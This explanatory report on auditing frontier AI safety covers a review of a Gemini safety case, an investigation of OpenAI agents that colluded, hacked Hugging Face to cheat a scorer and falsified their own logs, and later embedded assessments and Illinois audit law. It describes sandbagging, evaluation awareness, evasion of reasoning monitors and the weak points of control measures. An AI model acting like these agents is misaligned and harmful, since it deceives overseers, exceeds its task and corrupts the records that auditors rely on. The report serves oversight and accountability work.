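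The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. It divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For the insulin pump, the claim might be that no dose exceeds three units, and the evidence might be a log of 10,000 test doses. The safety case would also need an argument for why those tests represent real use.

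A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a step in the case. It may contradict the claim, as a record of a four-unit dose would, or undercut the evidence, for instance if the log came from an older version of the software. The builders have to answer each defeater or justify accepting the risk that remains. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

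Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The group then examined the scope of the case, drew up its own model of the system and worked out how the system might cause harm. Two reviewers then searched the argument for defeaters, which are reasons it might fail. Each took one branch of the argument and criticised the other's work. Other reviewers assessed the test results and checked the cited literature.

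The review's final list has 20 defeaters, 10 of which Phuong and colleagues had already acknowledged. They had noted, for example, that an AI may act faster than its overseers can follow and that they had compared the model with very few people. They still considered the case sound for the near future, but they did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why those risks were acceptable.

### Undefined harm and an undefined system

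The safety case's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Phuong and colleagues did not define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. A large software outage could count as severe under the reviewers' definition but not the company's, so some of the disagreement may be about the definition.

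The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim covers the language model alone or the model together with its memory, its tools and the software that runs it. They drew up a plausible system with 11 components, including the people who assign and approve work, and found that the tests covered only the language model.

It matters that the model was tested alone, because other components can supply abilities it lacks. If an employee includes an internal security document in a prompt, the model does not have to discover how the company's defences work. The reviewers describe a hypothetical researcher who tests an AI on a supposedly isolated computer that still has a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The AI would need hacking and planning skills to copy credentials and set itself up elsewhere. Stealth and situational awareness would help, but the reviewers do not consider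 them necessary.

The environment is also unclear. Phuong and colleagues wrote about "internal deployment", which could mean use by Google DeepMind alone or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android and Chrome. An auditor would need much stronger evidence for company-wide use, since a faulty change to either product could affect billions of people.

The safety case has only an informal time limit. Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not name a measurable result that would invalidate it sooner. The reviewers' main worry is that developers are trying to improve planning and situational awareness, because these make AI more useful.

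The short-term forecast seems to have been correct. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests and one of four stealth tests. Google judged its performance broadly similar to that of the 2.5 models. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on misalignment tests, but that Google considered it too inconsistent to reach the threshold.

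### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counterexamples

The comparison with employees had the weakest support. Phuong and colleagues cited "threat modelling and examples" in their diagram as evidence that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting the point. They also looked for cases in which people had caused such harm.

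On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people with ordinary access made a change without needing stealth, and the normal checks did not stop it.

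If the premise is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, the CrowdStrike outage refutes it. Knight Capital's losses are a weaker counterexample because they were below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But both incidents were accidents, and Phuong and colleagues were reasoning about sabotage. They could narrow the premise to say that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm on purpose.

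The accidents make this narrower premise less plausible, though they do not refute it. Someone who wanted to crash those computers could have submitted the same faulty update, and the same checks would presumably have let it through. But unlike someone who causes an accident, a saboteur would have to know in advance which faults the checks miss.

The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions a better counterexample, from the French bank Société Générale. A trader there deliberately hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008. Phuong and colleagues would have to argue that he was one of the exceptionally skilled people they exclude to save even the narrower premise.

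A defensible version of the premise is that ordinary people *rarely* cause severe harm on purpose. For an AI that gets many chances, an auditor then needs to know how often overseers catch a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s* and overseers catch it with probability *d*. Otherwise nothing happens and the AI can try again. If the company shuts the AI down the first time it catches an attempt, the probability that sabotage succeeds before then is

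*s* / (*s* + *d*).

With *s* at 0.1% and *d* at 50%, the probability is 0.2%, however many chances the AI gets. If overseers catch 1% of attempts instead of 50%, it rises to about 9%. The safety case contains no estimate of *d*.

### The counter-case against relying on human oversight

Barrett and colleagues also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. They are not arguments that the system will cause harm.

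One objection in the review concerns the safety case's reliance on human oversight. Phuong and colleagues did not specify who reviews the AI's work, how quickly those people can intervene or who can shut the AI down. The reviewers add that AI systems work faster than employees and may produce more than people can review. Copies of a model also share the same weights, so they may all fail in the same way. The model may also write code for the monitors that will later watch it or its successors, so those monitors would not be an independent safeguard.

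The reviewers expect overseers to trust AI too much. The mammography experiments support this expectation, since experienced readers overlooked many cancers that the software had missed. Google DeepMind's own tests of decision sabotage also support it. According to the review, current models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of cases.

In some respects, however, an AI is easier to oversee than an employee. A company can record everything the AI does, replay a task and run the same planted test hundreds of times. The comparison with employees might therefore be too pessimistic for a company that does these things, but an auditor would need to see that it does them.

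### The counter-case against product tests alone

Another counter-case is that no test of a model is enough without evidence about the organisation that builds it. Aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry don't accept product tests alone, and the reviewers give four reasons why AI companies should not either. A later version may behave differently from the one tested. The testing software may have faults, or the model may have tampered with it. Managers may weaken oversight under commercial pressure. The staff who run the tests may lack the competence or the freedom to report problems.

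Google ran its stealth and awareness tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a preview labelled 03-25, and outside testers examined one labelled 05-06, but Google's conclusion that the model was below every critical threshold covers versions up to 06-17. The changes between these versions may have been harmless, but an auditor would want to see records of those changes, especially since a single update to Waymo's software made its cars drive past stopped school buses.

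The outside testers offered some independent support for Google DeepMind's conclusion. They found the preview about as capable of scheming as other models they had evaluated, and not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They could use the model but not inspect its inner workings.

### How strongly the tests support the conclusion

The remaining counter-case concerns the tests. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could also fail the tests because it gives up easily or uses tools badly, even if it understands its situation.

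The reviewers find two stealth tests particularly informative, those on covering up traces and evading a monitor. Doing badly on the customer support test may reflect poor planning rather than a lack of stealth. The results for decision sabotage and Oversight Pattern count slightly against the claim that Gemini lacks stealth.

To weigh such evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the tests moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks them in real use. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlap.

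An example with made-up numbers illustrates this reasoning. Suppose a model that lacks an ability fails a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability and performs as well as it can fails 20% of the time. Failure is then 0.95 / 0.2 = 4.75 times as likely for the first model as for the second. An auditor who gave each possibility a 50% chance should be about 83% confident that the model lacks the ability after seeing it fail.

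Now suppose that a capable model has a probability *q* of recognising the tests and failing them on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging". Its probability of failing rises to

*q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*).

| *q* | Capable model fails | Auditor's confidence that a failing model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 90% | 92% | 51% |

When *q* is 90%, the auditor learns almost nothing from the tests. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would probably recognise those too. The reviewers point out that it is circular to trust a model's failure on tests of situational awareness. A model needs some situational awareness to sandbag, so trusting the failure already assumes that the model has little.

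### Models that recognise a test

By 2025, researchers had found that several models could recognise tests, an ability they call "evaluation awareness". *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better, following a power law. This means that multiplying a model's size by a given factor always changes the measured ability by the same proportion, so evaluation awareness may keep growing as developers build larger models.

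*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. The area under the curve, the measure Wong and colleagues applied to the sepsis alarm, was above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, compared with 0.5 for chance. This does not show that the models act on the difference, and the probe may partly have picked up differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

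Recognising a test can also change a model's behaviour without any sandbagging. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that evaluation awareness is much higher in Google's October 2026 model than before, but that the evidence about its effects is mixed. He quotes a passage in which Argon rejected a way of tampering with software because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". Argon made the right choice, but an auditor can't tell from this whether it would do the same if it did not expect anyone to publish the result.

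There is little sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in 2025. It succeeded on 42% of its attempts to get more tools and did about as well as people on a stealth test, and sandbagging would be expected to lower both results. This is weak evidence, because the model may have recognised only some of the tests and sandbagged only on those.

Reading a model's written reasoning can provide more evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google found 99.98% of transcripts comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the model's output. But such checks may become less reliable. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive, although this makes it worse at hard tasks.

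Evaluators have started to address the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this evaluation awareness, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another approach is to test what models tend to do as well as what they can do. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an experiment in which a Gemini 3 model reviews a series of software changes, including an upgrade to a monitor that detects scheming. A misaligned model would have a reason to find an excuse to reverse the upgrade. The model is less likely to recognise such a task as a test if it closely resembles everyday work.

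### Did the safety case influence a decision?

Barrett and colleagues held the safety case to the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system whose failure could be severe. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make that decision or meant it only as research. If it was research, the missing hazard records and risk targets are much less of a failing. The company may also have such records internally. The reviewers received none, so their finding that the published argument was incomplete does not establish that the company's safety work was incomplete.

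The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's wish to show that it was safe. This is a good way to find gaps but a poor way to judge how large the risk is, and the reviewers do not estimate the probability of severe harm. They praise the case for its clear structure, thoughtful tests and unusual openness about its weaknesses, and they regard the gaps as typical of the field. Google DeepMind had also released the tests for others to use, and publishing so much gave the reviewers more to criticise.

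The report on Gemini 3 Pro partly shows how Google has used the argument since. Google calls the tests "an additional way of assessing misalignment risk" and sets no explicit criteria for accepting that risk. But when outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances, Google's experts replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. Google therefore relied on the argument in its assessment, and the reviewers were right to hold it to a high standard.

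Ten days before the review appeared, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced a new capability level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches this level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. Google promises a safety case only for models that reach the framework's higher, "critical" levels. It might therefore not have to write a new safety case for a model with the abilities that Phuong and colleagues argued Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked.

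## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents and the assessments that followed

Barrett and colleagues had to judge Google DeepMind's safety case almost entirely from public documents. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the people who investigated an incident there in the summer of 2026 far more internal records than they could read.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have broken into Hugging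 Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

### The terms of the investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, and worked under contract to METR. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started that evening. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They published their report on 26 August.

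The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The outside investigation's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned remedies, as well as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and described the incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under those terms, the investigators could explain much of what the agents had done, but they had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI's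 precautions were good enough, as a safety audit would.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some figures and allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where noted in the report.

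OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a company's permission to return have an incentive to soften their criticism.

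### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of the agents' message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one transcript, and three people working full time would need more than 20 years to read them all.

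OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To check whether these were the right transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their set. OpenAI traced three more with a closer search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

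OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of them. They drew another 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. They concluded that the agents in the larger set had produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one untraced message in 100, the 95% upper confidence bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, so the sample alone supports a share of just over 95%, though OpenAI's selection method makes the stronger claim plausible. Many transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they could see a little over 90% of the activity.

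The investigators could run the test only because they had the whole message board to sample from. If OpenAI had given them only 285 transcripts, they could not have discovered that most of the activity was missing. They had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to request each dataset. They also had to take OpenAI's word that it had not edited the transcripts, although they noticed no sign that it had.

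The extra days changed both the findings and the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some of the records. One of their earlier searches for deception had missed the falsification.

### What the AI readers got wrong

Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, did most of the reading. The investigators ran 12 searches, each for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack or deceiving people. In each search, the model read every transcript in pieces, listed the relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The investigators read selected messages and passages themselves, but the reports came to well over a thousand pages, and they had no time to read much of the output from some of the searches.

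The investigators caught a number of mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had thought of alerting a person returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. The results also depended heavily on how a search was worded. The investigators report that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, but some looser searches had put the figure at around 50%.

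The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

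Greenblatt wrote on X that the analysis agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

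The investigators could check some of the AI's work against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action had happened, so the analysis agents helped write a program that estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators tested the program by hiding a known time and estimating it from the times around it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied 20 exact times for comparison. Nobody could supply correct answers about which agents had meant to deceive someone, so the investigators could not measure errors in the reports on that question in the same way.

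The investigators could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used to read the transcripts, had misled them on purpose. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly reporting on the conduct of its own copies. The investigators worried that reading so many transcripts of agents cooperating against the rules might make the model more inclined to do the same. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have recognised one.

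Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI might not have wanted to send its records to a competitor. The investigators would still have had to trust one AI to check another.

### Falsified records

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified the record of some of their own actions. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. False entries mislead human auditors equally, however, because auditors usually treat a log as a reliable account of what a system did.

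All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments and easy to recognise. This is partly to be expected even if worse ones existed, because crude falsifications are the easiest to find. The investigators also found several cases that their search had missed, so 96 is a minimum. If the search caught 60% of the affected transcripts, the true number would be 160, or about 12%.

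The investigators doubt that there was much more serious tampering. They argue that agents could hardly have gone straight from obvious experiments to falsifications that left no trace, so attempts of intermediate quality should have turned up, and none did. The argument is sensible, but it assumes the AI searches would have found those attempts.

Some agents also aimed to change existing entries. The investigators saw none succeed up to 13 July, the end of the period they examined. But OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained further access to its systems. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then, but they cannot rule it out.

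An auditor who wants to use logs as evidence therefore has to find out first whether the AI could have influenced them. Companies can protect entries from being changed later by immediately copying each one to a computer that the agents cannot reach. However, this would not prevent agents from writing a false entry in the first place, which is the kind of falsification that succeeded here.

Records kept by someone else are a better check on false entries. Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. This match is less reassuring than it would usually be, because the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems too.

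### Firm and weak conclusions

Wijk and colleagues call their answers preliminary, but they are confident that hundreds of agents cooperated through the message board and that all or nearly all of the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of them. They are also confident that agents knew the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this in its reasoning, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators could read many such passages themselves, so these conclusions depend less on the AI's summaries.

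The investigators are less sure about what did not happen. No agent in the transcripts appears to have warned a person about the attack, and the searches found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to avoid detection by people. The investigators say the searches could have missed much clearer examples if there were only a few. The same search method had overlooked falsified records, so an auditor should not treat finding nothing as proof that nobody was deceived.

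How much the agents gained by cooperating is also uncertain. They achieved some things that a single agent probably could not have, but they never found a general way to cheat the scorer, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination was a distraction. The analysis agents may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, so it is unclear whether they would have succeeded with more time.

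The investigators also could not rerun the research model to see how it behaved under other conditions. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests from other agents. The terms did not allow the investigators to pursue this question. It is probably the most useful one for preventing another incident, since the answer would indicate what OpenAI should change in its training.

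### The assessments announced in November

METR and Redwood also each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found gaps, and OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

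On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to act as "embedded assessors", outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with access to non-public systems and records. OpenAI said the assessments would also support its commitments under a White House accord. The table summarises the terms, using Mowshowitz's quotations from OpenAI's announcement and the assessors' own descriptions.

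| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records, all from that run |
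| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, approved staff |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo's task is the closest to testing a safety case. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms that keep them under control.
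2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the same four areas and adds that models might try to subvert the controls on their successors.

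The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. Finding no attempts in the records is good evidence only if an attempt would have been visible. Apollo could test that separately, for example by training a model to attempt subversion and seeing whether OpenAI's monitoring detects it. Apollo should also check whether the records could contain false entries, given what agents did in July.

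METR will examine a single run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR could miss problems that arise only in other runs. For example, the model behind most of the July attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of monitoring, but not yet on its scope.

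According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will investigate how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The tests apply to post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves. This work could be valuable even if Transluce never catches a model misbehaving, because a gap in the tests weakens every conclusion that OpenAI draws from them. The two organisations intend to follow up with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. Barrett and colleagues could not establish this for Google DeepMind's safety case.

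Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has a different role. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work is better understood as safety engineering than as an audit, because an organisation that helps improve a model is poorly placed to judge it independently later.

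### Who decides what the public learns

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

This right to explain omissions is important because a redaction can hide how strong a result is. Suppose Apollo reports that it found no subversion in a random sample of internal tasks, and OpenAI removes the sample size. Under the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on the share of tasks with detectable subversion is 0.3% if Apollo checked 1,000 tasks and 0.003% if it checked 100,000. Readers can't tell which bound applies, but Apollo can at least warn them that the number is missing and matters.

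METR and Redwood had weaker rights in the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce will not be able to make public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limitation because outsiders cannot test those models themselves.

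A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI from rumours, but it works badly for problems that left no record.

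### The dispute over employee-like access

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Many safety researchers say the November terms fall far short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four has access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use.

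Even Apollo, which can talk to employees, may talk only to those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such a rule will probably make employees hesitate to report a problem that managers would prefer to hide. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots. The investigators of the July incident had similar help, since they spoke to nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had put the datasets together.

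Mother Jones objects that OpenAI also often approves individual members of the assessors' teams, and can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. It compares this with the standard METR set out in October, under which outsiders would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

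Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. According to Mowshowitz, the stated grounds for firing them involved improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He fears the firings will make other employees more cautious with assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He said he had asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

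OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". OpenAI also says it developed the procedures with input from the assessors.

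AI companies legitimately worry that evaluators could take trade secrets to a competitor, as The Straits Times reports. This justifies some of the restrictions, such as having researchers in the pilot review use OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. The worry is a weaker reason for controlling whom the assessors may talk to, since they could sign the same confidentiality agreements as employees.

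The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has, and OpenAI does not claim otherwise in its replies. But an auditor may not need everything an employee has. To test whether OpenAI's selection of records was complete, the investigators in August needed the full message board and enough time to sample it. Apollo and Transluce will receive "selected" models, and their assessments will be much more convincing if they can also see the full list from which OpenAI chose them.

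A more serious gap, which Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Such a check would be the equivalent of the functional safety audit in IEC 61508, and the August investigation did not include one either. He still welcomes the assessments because OpenAI arranged them voluntarily and they could lead to better ones.

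Anthropic had first pledged to have independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made his own promise in response on 12 September. Boise State Public Radio says outside evaluators have already revealed something about the companies' work, and mentions a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. The report has raised concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without people. It covers the pace of development, so it does not establish whether Anthropic's safeguards work. To judge that, embedded evaluators at Anthropic would need the same things as those at OpenAI, including records they can sample themselves, staff who can speak freely and the right to say what the company has removed from their reports.

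## Who must be audited, what access auditors get and who pays them

OpenAI could largely set the terms for its embedded assessors because no American law required it to let them in. From 2028, one state, Illinois, will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had laws on what large developers must publish and report, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond them.

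### Which companies Illinois covers

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits only of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

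The Act deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

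A hospital that uses a language model for diagnosis therefore needs no audit under the Act. If the model gave fatally wrong advice about one patient in each of 60 hospitals, the deaths would not count as a catastrophe, because they would be separate incidents and wrong advice is not on the list.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

Section 10 of the Act requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 and describes any material deviations. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether it has given senior staff enough power to put the framework into practice.

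This is close to what IEC 61508 calls a functional safety audit, which examines procedures. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have staff test every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and to have a named executive approve the result. The auditor can find the test report and the signature. The developer may have complied even if the test is too easy to reveal a dangerous model, because the Act sets no maximum level of risk.

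Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with Section 10 may therefore be able to demand the evidence behind a developer's public claim that its model is safe. It is too early to know whether auditors will interpret their task so broadly.

The Act also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but this duty is in Section 15 and the audit covers only Section 10. An auditor has to check that the developer has a procedure for handling incidents, but not that it reported them. Yet Section 17, which lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, accepts only those whose audits cover incident reporting.

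### Who may audit, and what they may see

The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who know about the safety of frontier models, but it does not require a licence. Their work must meet generally accepted auditing standards, which are still at an early stage for frontier AI. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the amount may not depend on the findings. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may work for the same developer.

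Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The Act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. The developer may protect secrets by restricting note-taking and copying and by making auditors read documents on its premises. These limits may be tolerable for a 50-page policy, but an auditor who could only read long transcripts on a company's screen would get through very few. Wijk and colleagues needed AI to search about 1,300 such transcripts from OpenAI.

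Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed, which should help readers judge how much the auditor saw. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. Even the state's attorney general and emergency management agency are entitled only to a redacted copy.

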